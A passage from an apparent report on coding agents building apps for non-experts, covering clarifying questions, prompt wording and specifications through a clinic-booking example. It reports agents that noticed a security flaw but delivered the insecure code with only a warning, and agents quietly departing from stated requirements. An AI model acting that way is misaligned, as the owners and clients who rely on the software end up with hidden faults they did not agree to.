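An owner would naturally stop at step 4 and conclude that the login works. Melzer inferred the builders' thinking from the sites, not from interviews, but it would explain why people who cared enough to add a login still exposed their data.

### Faults that time exposes

Some faults take much longer to appear than Moltbook's. Bob Starr discovered an injection flaw in his AI-built website several months after launch, according to a case from The Verge retold in TMTPost's *AI 批量造 App，也在批量埋雷*. In the Lovable projects that Crissy Field examined, data thieves could have exploited the fault for at least a year, according to Handelsblatt.

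A platform change can also remove a protection after the owner has checked it. TMTPost reports that in February 2026 the platform Lovable accidentally restored access to the chat histories of public projects while reorganising its permission settings. In April, a researcher showed that a free account could reach other users' chats, source code and database credentials. The researcher said they had reported the problem 48 days earlier.

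Improvements to a platform don't necessarily reach old apps either. As KIberblick notes, Supabase's stricter settings for new projects don't change the permissions on existing tables. If the clinic launched its app before the change, the owner could read about the safer settings and wrongly assume they applied to the clinic's data.

### What only real use can reveal

Some requirements become clear only when people use the app, so waiting until somebody has listed them all is not a good answer. After a week, the clinic might learn that parents want to book for two children at once, or that older clients ring the receptionist because they never read the confirmation. These problems arise in ordinary use, and neither the owner nor the agent could easily have predicted them from the original sentence.

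Waseem and colleagues recommend vibe coding for early exploration partly for this reason. When they wanted a way to preview code changes, a single prompt produced a working version within minutes, so they could judge the idea before committing to a detailed design.

Releasing the clinic's app to a few clients would also reveal some ordinary faults. If ten clients each used it 20 times, the 200 sessions would have an 87% chance of exposing a fault that affects one session in 100, but only an 18% chance of exposing one that affects one in 1,000. The trial would probably not reveal a leak, since the clients would have no reason to alter the requests their browsers send.

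A small release also protects the clinic only if strangers cannot reach the data. Waseem and colleagues list internal tools as a suitable use for vibe coding, yet many of the apps that Red Access and Pluto found were internal tools meant for a few coworkers. The clinic owner might invite ten clients and still expose their records to everyone on the internet. It would be safer to have someone check the access rules first and to leave medical notes out of the app during the trial.

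## Asking the user before building

An agent can prevent some of these failures by asking the owner a question before it writes any code. Huang and colleagues found that agents seldom ask unless told to. Asking about everything would also work badly, because the clinic's app involves hundreds of small decisions and the owner would probably stop reading carefully after the first dozen questions.

### When a question is worth asking

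A question is worth asking when

p × L × a > c

Here p is the chance that the agent's guess is wrong, L is the loss from that error, a is the chance that the user can answer, and c is the loss from interrupting the user.

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents on long tasks, gives most of the reasoning behind this rule. Questions interrupt the user and delay the work, and too many of them make the user trust the agent less. An ideal agent therefore asks only when the expected value of the answer outweighs these drawbacks. *LHAW* also ranks missing details by how critical they are and how hard they are to guess, which corresponds to *L* × *p*. The ranking leaves out *a*, which matters a great deal when the user is a beginner.

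Suppose an interruption costs the clinic the equivalent of $2. The other figures in the table are also invented.

| Question | Chance the guess is wrong (p) | Cost of the error (L) | Chance the owner can answer (a) | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Which shade of green should the buttons be?" | 70% | $1 | 100% | $0.70 |
| "How late can a client cancel without paying?" | 50% | $300 | 95% | $142.50 |
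| "Which row-level policy should the appointments table have?" | 10% | $20,000 | 5% | $100 |

The agent should pick a shade of green itself, because the clinic's owner can change it later with one sentence. It should ask about cancellations, because it can't work out what this clinic charges for them from what it knows about clinics in general.

The third question also passes the test, but only because the stakes are so high. The rule assumes that an owner who can't answer will admit it. A real owner might instead pick whichever option sounds simplest, and the agent might then abandon a correct guess. If b is the chance of such a wrong answer, the value of asking becomes

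p × a × L − (1 − p) × b × L

With b at 10%, this is $100 − $1,800, so asking the question leaves the clinic $1,700 worse off on average. If the agent asks "May one client see another's name?" instead, the chance of a correct answer might rise to 95% and the chance of a wrong one fall to 1%. Asking is then worth $1,900 − $180 = $1,720.

The agent also has to estimate p, and it may be badly overconfident. If it has never considered whether bookings are private, it acts as if p were zero.

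### Comparing candidate programs

One way to estimate p is to have the model write the same program several times and see whether the results agree. Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *ClarifyGPT*, introduced this method for finding questions. Suppose the clinic owner asks the agent to "charge clients for late cancellations":

1. The model writes some test inputs, and a simple program varies them to produce many more. One input might be a client who cancels at 3 p.m. on Monday for an appointment at 9 a.m. on Tuesday.
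2. The model writes several candidate programs from the same request.
3. The system runs every candidate on every input. If all the outputs match, it treats the request as clear and delivers one of the candidates.
4. If they differ, the system groups the candidates by their outputs. One group charges the Monday client because 18 hours is less than a day's notice. Another charges only for cancellations on the day of the appointment.
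5. The model compares a program from each group, works out which part of the request caused the difference, and writes a question about it.
6. The system adds the question and the user's answer to the request, and the model writes the final program.

Mu and colleagues tested whether asking the user questions first improved GPT-4's code on 427 short Python problems. The system flagged 140 of them as unclear and asked roughly three questions about each. When people answered the questions, the share of programs that passed their tests rose from 71.0% to 80.8%. An older tool that asked questions whether or not the request was clear reached only 73.8%.

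The ten people who answered were researchers, students and developers with at least three years' experience of Python. They were working out what somebody else had wanted, and they saw test cases with the expected results, which are good evidence that a clinic owner doesn't have.

The method can lead to a pointless question when candidates behave differently because one of them has a bug. It can also miss a gap in the request when all the candidates omit the same thing. If ten candidate booking programs all lack an access rule, they will all show a client's booking to a stranger, and the system will treat the request as clear.

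### CONTRA

*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reverses the order. Its system, released in October 2026, first collects possible questions and then writes programs to check whether the answers matter.

1. The model lists questions about the request, each with two plausible answers. It repeats this in rounds, working partly from the existing list and partly from scratch, until two rounds in a row add nothing new or it reaches a set limit.
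2. It drops questions that don't concern the program's required behaviour.
3. It drops questions that the request already answers. To do so, it must cite wording that supports one answer and rules out the other.
4. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume the first answer and three that assume the second. It runs all six on at least seven shared inputs.
5. It keeps the question if, on at least one input, most programs in each group agree with one another but the two groups give different outputs.
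6. It asks one question at a time, and after each answer it reconsiders whether the others are still needed.

Because step 5 uses a majority vote, one faulty program can't create a question by itself. The new order also helps with shared omissions. If the model lists "May one client see another's booking?" in step 1, it has to write programs for both answers, even if all the programs it would otherwise have written let clients see each other's bookings.

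The model still has to generate the question, and the check in step 5 can discard a good one. For example, two versions of the clinic's app might behave identically on every ordinary input and differ only when two clients press the button at once, which the check could miss. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that failing to find a difference does not prove that two versions are equivalent.

The system was tested on ClarifyCodeBench, which lists the questions an agent should ask for each of 419 incomplete programming tasks. The test added 80 complete tasks, which need no clarification. The table averages the results of GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with at most five questions per task.

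| Method | Share of questions asked that were needed | Share of needed questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to decide for itself | 41.6% | 19.3% |
| Adding a second agent that reviews the decision (Ask-or-Assume) | 33.0% | 23.6% |
| ClarifyGPT | 16.6% | 28.3% |
| CONTRA | 45.4% | 38.0% |

CONTRA found about twice as many of the needed questions as the models did alone, but still missed 62% of them. A slightly lower share of its questions were unnecessary.

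The finished code improved much less. GPT-5.5 went from asking 15% of the needed questions to asking 37%, but the share of incomplete tasks with working code rose only from 62.5% to 64.6%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share with working code rose from 56.1% to 57.3%. The models may have guessed many of the answers correctly without asking, in which case p was low. They may also have received the right answers and still written faulty code. Fang and colleagues do not separate these explanations.

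They also built a plugin for Claude Code that applies a similar check after the agent has finished. It lists decisions the agent made without asking, with an alternative where one exists. On 40 small tasks, the plugin listed 262 decisions, of which 116 came from an independent review of the code and did not appear in the agent's own report. The plugin interrupts the user only once, and the clinic owner could easily respond to a decision such as "clients who cancel with less than 24 hours' notice pay the full price". But the plugin's demonstration also lists items such as the minimum version of a software library, which would mean nothing to the owner.

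### How much answers help

Answers make a larger difference when the missing information is hard to guess. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a model shorten 500 reports of problems in open-source Python projects, removing details such as error messages. They then compared agents given the full reports, agents given only the short ones, and agents given the short ones but required to question a simulated user.

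Asking the user questions improved every model's results, by up to 74% over working from the short report alone, but no model did as well as it did with the full report. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-report performance, and the weakest model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached 54%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones would probably use the answers better.

The Claude Sonnet models searched the code before asking questions, and asked only about what they couldn't find there. Qwen 3 Coder asked about six questions per task, compared with four for Claude Sonnet 4, but gained only slightly more information. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about implementation details that the person who reported the problem would not know.

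Telling complete requests from incomplete ones was harder. When asking was optional and the prompt strongly encouraged it, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly decided whether to ask 89% of the time. Llama 3.1 asked about almost everything, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked, however strongly the prompt encouraged it.

Pu and colleagues tested newer models on 285 incomplete tasks from three benchmarks. In one benchmark, agents use online tools to complete tasks such as finding and analysing data. A task counted as a success if the agent completed it at least once in three attempts.

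| Model | Without questions | With questions | Questions per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47% | 78% | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 71% | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42% | 74% | 1.7 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 each gained 32 points, but GPT-5.2 asked about twice as many questions. The agents' most common mistake in asking questions was combining several in one message, which makes a partial answer more likely.

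Vague wording could do more harm than a missing detail. When Pu and colleagues replaced a file's name with "the file", agents often confidently picked a file. When they deleted the reference, agents were sometimes more likely to notice the gap and ask.

In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) measured how quickly agents find what is missing from a request. They made 2,250 ambiguous tasks from 750 short programming problems by removing the goal, removing a technical condition, or replacing a precise term with a vague one. A script simulated the user. GPT-5-Coder, one of eleven agents tested, identified 66% of the missing conditions in its first reply and recovered 95% by the end of the conversation. It took an average of 1.5 turns to recover a condition, while Qwen2.5-Coder took 2.4. An agent limited to one round of questions may therefore miss much that a short conversation would reveal.

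### Which missing information matters most

An agent with a limited number of questions should ask about whatever affects the result most. To measure this, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, sorted the gaps in 112 poorly specified software problems into six kinds, then had a model rewrite complete problem descriptions to introduce one to three of these kinds of gap. An agent's success rate was 23.7% on 700 of the rewritten problems, compared with 43.8% on the complete versions.

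They then estimated how much each kind of information contributed to success by averaging its effect over different combinations of the other kinds. The table gives each kind's share of the total. The example questions are invented and concern a clinic whose booking page has stopped working.

| Kind of information | Share of estimated importance | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| What is going wrong | 34% | "What message appears when the booking fails?" |
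| How to carry out the repair | 18% | "Must the app keep using the same text-message service?" |
| Versions and settings | 16% | "Which phone and browser was the client using?" |
| How to reproduce the problem | 14% | "What did the client press just before it?" |
| What should happen instead | 11% | "Should the client be able to choose another time?" |
| Outside documents | 7% | "Can you send the insurer's rules for this form?" |

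This ranking is tentative because the uncertainty ranges overlap. It also comes from one fairly small model repairing existing programs. When the clinic owner first asks for an app, there is no error message yet, and the most useful questions will usually be about what the app should do. The ranking is more relevant later, when something breaks.

The study also examined which questions users can answer, counting a question as answerable if the complete description contained the answer. Answerable questions tended to ask for something the user could see or copy, an exact value, a small piece of information, or the result of a simple action. For example, "Which Python version?" is answerable, but "What is the middleware execution order?" probably isn't. Even for GPT-5, only 37% of questions were answerable.

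Vijayvargiya and colleagues used these findings to train a small model, CLARITI, to ask questions on behalf of a coding agent. They rewarded it for asking about important gaps, asking questions users could answer, and avoiding repetition.

| Source of the questions | Questions per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |
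| None needed, complete description | 0 | 41.6% |

CLARITI did about as well as GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. When the researchers removed the reward for answerability, its success rate fell to 24.4%, and they concluded that unanswerable questions actively harm the agent's work. GPT-5 nano's results make that conclusion less certain, because its questions were no more answerable than those CLARITI asked without that reward, but they still raised the success rate to 29.6%.

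### More questions and worse specifications

Each additional question may help less once an agent has asked the most useful ones. Pu and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with different descriptions of the user. When told the user was a busy executive, the agent asked 124 questions in 300 attempts, and its average progress on the tasks rose by 16.7 points. When told the user was a supervisor waiting to help, it asked 266 questions, and its progress rose by 25.6 points. The extra 142 questions added about 9 points, roughly half as much per question as the first 124.

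Extra questions can also make the result worse. *Eliciting Specifications* (Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that asked up to three or ten questions before a model wrote a machine-checkable specification. In the best case, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 asking and GPT-5.6 writing, the share of correct specifications rose by 6.3 points to 65.6%. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 did both jobs, it got fewer specifications right than it did without questions, even though the simulated developer who answered had the correct solution. An answer therefore helps only if the model can use it correctly in the final product.

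SpecBench comes closer to the clinic's situation because it starts with a vague idea for a new application. The benchmark, described in *Turning Intent into Specifications* by Wang, Han and colleagues, has 50 software projects and 48 simulated users who differ in technical experience, priorities and patience. The agent sees the user's request and a summary of earlier conversations about other projects, and can then ask up to five or ten questions.

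*The Next Bottleneck for Coding Agents Isn’t Code*, published in May 2026, found that asking the user more questions does "not necessarily lead to better specifications". The study raised the limit from five questions to ten in two tasks. In the first, the agent predicted how the user would answer 80 design questions, and the higher limit improved Claude Code's predictions in 67% of cases and Gemini CLI's in 57%. In the second, the agent wrote a specification, which a panel of models scored from 1 to 5 on qualities such as coverage and consistency. The extra questions added little to these scores and sometimes lowered them.

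Gemini CLI often stopped asking questions too early and misjudged what the user wanted, while Claude Code and Cursor CLI usually kept asking until they reached the limit, whether or not the remaining points mattered.

Wang and colleagues therefore built an agent called Buddy, which tries to settle most decisions without the user:

1. Buddy drafts a specification and lists the choices it leaves open, with four options for each.
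2. It builds a profile of the user from earlier conversations, such as "prefers simple solutions".
3. Three simulated copies of the user choose among the options. One copy has the whole profile, one has about 80% of it and one has none.
4. If all three confidently choose the same option, Buddy adopts it.
5. Buddy asks the real user about the remaining choices, starting with the question that should reduce its uncertainty most.

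Buddy's specifications scored 4.28 on average, against 4.24 for Claude Code, 4.19 for Cursor CLI and 3.52 for Gemini CLI. Its lead over Claude Code was negligible, but Buddy asked far fewer questions.

The design has two drawbacks for the clinic. A first-time user has no earlier conversations, so Buddy would have little to build a profile from. Buddy also lists only choices connected with something in the user's request, which stops the project from growing but could exclude what the owner forgot. The owner's sentence mentions clients and bookings, so Buddy might well ask who can see a booking, but it is less likely to ask how long the clinic must keep its records.

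### Simulated users who know the answers

Most of these results depend on the user having the missing information, which the simulated owner in Liu and colleagues' benchmark lacks. The table lists who answered the agents' questions.

| Study | Who answered | What they could consult |
|---|---|---|
| ClarifyGPT | Ten people with Python experience and, in other tests, a model | Test cases with the expected results |
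| Ambig-SWE | A model | The full report and the names of the files to change |
| ClarEval | A script | Answers based on people's notes about each task |
| LHAW | A model | The original task and the deleted text |
| *Asking What Matters* | A model | The complete description |
| *Eliciting Specifications* | A model | The correct solution and its tests |
| SpecBench | A model playing a particular user | That user's background and preferences |

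The clinic owner has no complete version of the task in which to look up the missing privacy rule. Several of these studies in effect assume a user who can answer nearly every question (*a* close to 1), so they probably overstate the benefit for a beginner. If answers raise an agent's success rate by 32 percentage points and a beginner can answer only 40% of the same questions, the gain might be nearer 13 points, and smaller still if some of the answers were wrong.

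Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge in *Ambig-SWE* that their simulated user may be more cooperative than a real one, while Allaham and colleagues make no claim about human users. SpecBench's simulated users are somewhat more realistic. One of them, asked about automated testing and release tools, might reply "I don't think I use any of those things", which means the agent has wasted a question.

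Other researchers are also making simulated users harder to work with. *AcCoRD* (2026) includes preferences that a user forms only after the agent brings up relevant information. The clinic owner's views on simultaneous bookings are of this kind. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains an assistant with simulated users who may run out of patience, then tests it with real people, though they are creating images rather than software.

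Simulated answers may not overstate how much clarifying questions help when the users are experienced. In the ClarifyGPT experiments, GPT-4 passed 80.8% of the problems when people answered the questions and 78.7% when the answers were simulated. But those people could read the test cases, so the comparison provides no evidence about users who lack that information.

### Asking about consequences

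An owner who can't discuss concurrency can still say what should happen when two people want the same slot. An agent can describe many other technical choices by their consequences too. Buddy does this when it lists choices. For a personal website, it might offer a fully public site, a public site with hidden contact details, a password-protected site, or one open only to invited visitors. The user can choose among these without knowing how a server enforces them.

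| Technical question | The same decision as a consequence |
|---|---|
| "Should the appointments table have row-level security?" | "May one client see another's name?" |
| "Which user roles do you need?" | "May the receptionist read the doctor's notes?" |
| "Should deletion cascade to related rows?" | "If you delete a client, should their past appointments disappear too?" |
| "What is your data retention policy?" | "How many years should the app keep the records of a client who has left?" |

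The program comparisons in ClarifyGPT and CONTRA can supply such questions almost ready-made, because they find a specific situation where two versions of a program behave differently. The agent could describe the client who cancels on Monday afternoon and ask whether that client should pay. Asking a user to approve or reject an example test works similarly.

Rewording does not help with every question. The owner may understand the last question in the table and still not know how long the law requires a clinic to keep its records. The agent would do better to look up the rule and ask only which country the clinic is in.

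Some evidence from real people supports asking users about consequences. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) studied business users who analyse data with AI. It describes them as knowing their field well but lacking the technical knowledge to judge the AI's approach. A question about clients and receptionists draws on knowledge such users have.

*Helping the Helper* (2026) is the closest test of whether beginners can answer an AI's questions, though it covers technical support. In the study, 34 people aged 63 to 91 read follow-up questions that a model had written about technology problems. They said they could answer in 79.8% of cases and might be able to in another 10.0%. People with stronger digital skills were slightly more likely to say they could answer (correlation 0.18). These figures are encouraging, but the participants only judged whether they could answer, and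 people sometimes overestimate what they know.

Users also seem to like being asked. *Curiosity by Design* (Darji and Lutellier, 2025) found that participants strongly preferred a coding assistant that asked about vague requests over one that answered immediately. This suggests that users don't much mind being interrupted, at least for a few good questions, but not that the answers were correct. None of these studies had beginners answer an agent's questions about an application they needed and then checked whether the finished software kept its data private.

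## Better prompts, written specifications and tests

An owner can also put more in writing without waiting for the agent's questions, by adding a sentence to the request, approving a specification that the agent drafts, or agreeing on tests that the finished app must pass. Each of these helps in some experiments, but none can supply a requirement that neither the owner nor the agent thinks of.

### One added sentence

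A general reminder about security takes the least effort. Wu and colleagues reran four models on all 450 LSCBench tasks with an added sentence asking for code "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities".

| Model | Working and secure, without the reminder | Working and secure, with it | Working, with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% | 87.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% | 87.6% |
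| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% | 70.4% |

The reminder helped three of the models a good deal, but even GPT-5.6-Sol, which gained the most, left 47% of its working programs vulnerable.

With the reminder, these three models wrote working and secure code for about half the tasks that involved memory safety, file handling or loading uploaded data. Their code still almost never withheld the right data or refused the right addresses. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models lack some knowledge of secure coding. In those last two categories, the models may also lack knowledge of the application, since the word "secure" doesn't specify which data are private.

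The clinic owner can supply that knowledge by writing "clients may see only their own bookings". Liu and colleagues' results suggest that such a specific sentence would help. Once the instruction spelled out the requirements their agents had repeatedly failed, the agents met 84% of them.

### Replaying 70 vulnerabilities

Deng and colleagues compared several ways of wording a request. They chose 70 vulnerabilities from their audit of public applications and restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared. They then asked an agent to build the same feature and checked by hand whether the same or a similar flaw came back.

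The baseline prompt gave GPT-5.6-Terra a short request like one a non-expert might write. Four other versions asked for the same feature in different words, without revealing the flaw. Each version ran 210 times, three times for each vulnerability. Tests of two other models and a security-hardened harness brought the total to 1,680 runs.

| Prompt | All flaws that came back | Flaws from hidden security rules that came back |
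|---|---|---|
| Short request | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Short request, plus a request for well-structured code | 22.9% | 24.2% |
| Short request, plus an instruction to review the changes | 23.8% | 24.2% |
| Short request, plus a request for production-ready code | 11.0% | 6.1% |
| Detailed request with technical instructions | 45.7% | 36.4% |

Asking for production-ready code more than halved the number of flaws. It helped more than switching to the stronger GPT-5.6-Sol, which reintroduced 26.2% of the flaws with the short request. The clinic owner could add the phrase without knowing anything about security, but it may do less for other requirements. In Mahmud and colleagues' crash tests, telling models that the code would run in production prevented only a small share of half-finished writes.

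The detailed prompt made the results much worse. After reading records of the agents' work, Deng and colleagues concluded that technical instructions led the agent to follow the request more literally and left less room for its own judgment about security. This resembles the literal execution that Liu and colleagues describe. Alternatively, some of the technical instructions may themselves have steered the agent towards an unsafe design. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, but both support the researchers' advice that users should avoid technical details they don't fully understand. An owner who copies a technical prompt from the internet could easily end up with a less secure app.

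The same prompt could also give different results. In 22% of the combinations of flaw and setup, the flaw came back in some of the three runs but not in others.

### Noticing a risk and leaving it

The flaw returned in 434 of the 1,680 runs. In 90 of those (20.7%), the agent acknowledged the risk but delivered the insecure code anyway. It often wrote a warning, a code comment or a recommendation instead of fixing the problem. The flaws in these 90 runs were therefore ordinary bugs, not specification gaps.

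A general instruction to review the changes made little difference. The flaw came back in 50 runs, compared with 54 at baseline, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

*Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) found something similar when agents had decided to handle a requirement differently from what the task stated. When GPT-5.6-Luna was asked to review its plan for mistakes, its pass rate was 44.2%, close to the 43.4% without help. The rate rose to 49.6% with a longer method that put the agent in the role of an adviser, asked whether it had departed from any stated requirement, and then had it reconsider. An agent that has accepted a shortcut may not regard it as a mistake, so asking about departures from the request is more likely to reveal it.

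### Which details help

Extra detail can also make software much better. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) gave each of 72 people one of two small Python tasks to complete with ChatGPT-4o. One task, similar to the clinic's problem, was to suggest free times for a meeting. Its description used the phrase "typical working hours" without defining it.

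The participants worked in three groups:

- One group could prompt the model however they liked.
- Another first filled in a light template with the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions.
- A third filled in a fuller template, which also had headings for things that must always hold, things the program must never do, unusual cases, and how to choose between several valid results.

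Each program then underwent 33 hidden tests. Compared with free prompting, the light template reduced failures by 8.7% and the fuller one by 47.2%. The fuller template reduced failures most for rules that must always hold (66.1%) and for unsupported assumptions (59.5%).

The fuller template also made people more realistic about their programs. Participants who didn't have the extra headings overestimated how well their programs would do by about 23 percentage points. Those who used the fuller template wrote better programs but judged them more cautiously.

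The experiment probably overstates how much a template would help the clinic owner. All the participants had taken a course in requirements engineering, and the hidden tests covered much the same categories as the fuller template's headings. A heading such as "What must the app never do?" could still easily remind the owner of privacy, but it would not help with simultaneous bookings if the owner had never heard of them.

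These results may be consistent with those of Deng and colleagues. The fuller template adds statements about what must be true of the program, whereas technical instructions specify how to build it. An agent can meet the requirement "no slot may have two bookings" in several safe ways, but an instruction to keep the bookings in the browser rules out most of them.

*RealSWE* (2026), a benchmark of realistic requests, also found that content matters more than wording. None of its eight comparisons of writing style showed a significant effect. For bug fixes, removing several kinds of supporting information, including reproduction code and environment details, changed the success rate by only 1.8 percentage points on average. Stating the desired behavior consistently helped.

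Even a full description leaves many faults in the software. *Compiling Large Multi-Modal Requirement Documents into Runnable Software Systems* (2026) tested an agent system called ARC on Android apps. ARC passed 18.3% of the test suites with partial descriptions and 31.7% with full ones.

### Specification-driven development

In specification-driven development, the agent writes down what it intends to build and asks for approval before it writes any code. Piskala (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development*, describes this as treating the specification, not the code, as the main product. GitHub's Spec Kit and Amazon's Kiro are two popular tools for it, and they follow roughly the same steps:

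1. The user describes the app, and the agent drafts the requirements.
2. The user corrects or approves them, and the agent drafts a technical design.
3. The user reviews the design, and the agent divides the work into tasks.
4. The agent writes the code, one task at a time.

For the clinic, the documents might contain entries like these.

| Part | Entry | Can the owner judge it? |
|---|---|---|
| User story | A client picks a free time and receives a confirmation | Yes |
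| Acceptance scenario | Given one free slot, when Ana and Ben both press the button, then one gets it and the other sees that it has gone | Yes |
| Requirement | A client can read only their own bookings | Yes |
| Assumption | Every booking goes through the app | Yes, and it is false |
| Design | A row-level policy compares each appointment's client number with the login | No |
| Task | Add a uniqueness rule on doctor and start time | No |

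The owner's original sentence covered only the user story. The assumption may be the most useful entry, because the owner knows about the receptionist's paper diary and can correct the agent before it builds anything. Without the document, the agent would have made the same assumption silently.

All of this depends on the agent writing the right entries. If it leaves out simultaneous bookings, the owner will probably approve the document anyway. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (Claudino, Xing and colleagues, 2026) notes that a specification can fill every section of a template and still leave assumptions unstated.

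A specification can also include standing rules. *Constitutional Spec-Driven Development* (2026) proposes a fixed list of security rules that every later document and piece of code must follow. It reports 73% fewer vulnerabilities, but only from its own case study of a single banking application. A clinic owner could use such a list, but someone with security knowledge would have to write it first.

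### Vendors' claims and independent evidence

The companies that make these tools claim better quality, more predictable results or faster delivery. Spec Kit reportedly cuts the time needed to produce planning documents from about 12 hours to 15 minutes. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) repeats this figure but warns that nobody has independently validated it, and that Spec Kit had received no independent academic evaluation by April 2026. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't measure the quality of the finished software.

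*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) has since reported a controlled experiment on specifications modeled on Spec Kit's template. Kimi K3 worked on five bug fixes in existing projects, each described in twelve ways, over 2,700 runs. The descriptions ranged from a full specification to a bare user story, and Smékal also removed sections of the full version one at a time.

No cut had a clear effect on how often the agent solved the task. This is only weak evidence that specifications don't improve code, because the agent solved four of the five tasks at least 98% of the time and had almost no room to improve. It also had existing code to read, unlike the clinic's agent.

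The agent's runs did cost 29.7% more with only a user story than with the full specification, not counting the work of writing the specification. Removing the acceptance scenarios, the "given, when, then" cases, consistently made the agent take more steps. Removing the success criteria, which state the same requirements in general terms, had no measurable effect. The concrete cases seem to be the most useful part of the specification, and they are also the easiest for the clinic owner to check.

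Claudino and colleagues looked for a link between specifications and software quality in 114 open-source projects. In the third of projects with the best specifications, bug fixes made up 11.8% of the changes, compared with 20.4% in the third with the worst. But the projects with better specifications also had about four times as many contributors, so they may have been better run. Results for bug and vulnerability density were mixed, and the researchers treat the comparison as a source of hypotheses.

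For *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built tools for spec-driven development, and read online discussions. Most interviewees thought specifications made agents more reliable, but they couldn't separate this effect from improvements in the models. Some people posting online were more doubtful. One team that had used the method for months wrote, "We couldn't prove it improved the code". The team also found that the method typically took about twice as long and used two to three times as many tokens, the units of text that AI providers charge for.

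Agarwal and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit may come from making developers work out what they want before they delegate the job to an agent. If so, a clinic owner who spends an hour describing an ordinary Monday might get much of the benefit without a special tool. Nobody has tested this directly, but the researchers propose an experiment in which some people write a specification that the agent never sees.

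### Approval without understanding

The approval step assumes that the user reads the document and can tell whether it is right, but neither is certain even among professionals. Agarwal and colleagues found that most people who used the tools, rather than built them, read only parts of specifications or had other agents review them. In the public projects they examined, bots wrote 68.5% of the line-by-line comments on specifications.

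Owners are less likely to read a long specification carefully, and will probably skim the first page before approving it. *Specification Portability Across LLM Development Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which Kiro's specification ran to about 1,597 lines and Gemini's to about 193, yet the longer one did not consistently lead to better software.

The documents also tend to mix decisions the owner can make with ones they can't. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that 77.6% of the specification files in their sample of public projects contain implementation detail, although the guidance for Spec Kit and a similar tool, OpenSpec, is to leave it out. A clinic owner can judge whether clients should see each other's names, but not whether a row-level policy enforces that decision. If the owner approves a document containing both, the approval gives the agent no information about whether the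 policy works, but it may make the owner feel responsible for it.

A mistake in the specification can also spread to the code and tests when one agent writes all three. Suppose the agent wrongly assumes that any logged-in user may read the calendar. It will include that rule in the specification and follow it in the code, and the tests will pass because they check for the same rule.

Specifications can also go out of date. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, a login expires after 30 minutes under the specification, and a later change sets it to 60. An automatic check can find the disagreement but can't determine which number is right. The clinic owner would have to remember what they had decided and why.

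### From tests to proofs

Lahiri objects that a program cannot check code against specifications written in ordinary language, including those from Spec Kit. He instead proposes machine-checkable specifications, which can take several forms.

| Form | Example for the clinic | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Ana books Tuesday at ten, and Ben's request for the same slot fails | The app behaves correctly in this case |
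| Contract checked while the program runs | After every booking, the slot has exactly one client | A violation raises an error when it happens |
| Logical contract with a proof | No possible sequence of bookings gives a slot two clients | The rule holds for every input the contract covers |
| Specialised language | A complete formal description of the booking rules, from which a tool generates the code | The code matches the description by construction |

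The forms lower in the table give stronger guarantees but require more work and a more complete description. Lahiri doesn't expect every project to need proofs. A few tests on the points where a request is most ambiguous may be enough for a simple program.

Models can already write some useful specifications. In one study that Lahiri reviews, models wrote contracts for large Java projects that caught one in eight real bugs. But most of the research concerns small, self-contained functions. Lahiri lists simultaneous activity and stored data among the remaining problems, and many of the clinic's missing requirements involve these.

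### Sound and complete specifications

A specification can itself be wrong, so Lahiri defines two properties for judging it. A specification is sound if it accepts correct behaviour and complete if it rejects incorrect behaviour.

To measure them, let S(i, o) be true when specification S accepts output o for input i, and let T be a set of tests that pair inputs with correct outputs. S is sound on T if

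S(i, o) is true for every (i, o) in T

To measure completeness, a program changes each correct output into a wrong one and counts how often S notices:

completeness = wrong outputs rejected ÷ wrong outputs tried

Suppose a user asks for the numbers that appear in both of two lists. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the correct result is 2, 3. A loose specification requires every number in the result to appear in both lists and the result to contain no duplicates. A strict specification also requires the result to include every number the lists share.

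| Output | Correct? | Loose specification | Strict specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 | yes | accepts | accepts |
| 2, 3, 4 | no | rejects | rejects |
| 2, 2, 3 | no | rejects | rejects |
| 2 | no | accepts | rejects |
| an empty list | no | accepts | rejects |

Both specifications are sound on this test because they accept the correct output. The loose one rejects two of the four wrong outputs, so its completeness is 50%, while the strict one's is 100%. A specification that required the output to be as long as the first list would be unsound, because it would reject the correct output.

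The loose specification is a real one that GPT-4 wrote in a formal language. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but an automatic check found that a program could satisfy it by always returning an empty list.

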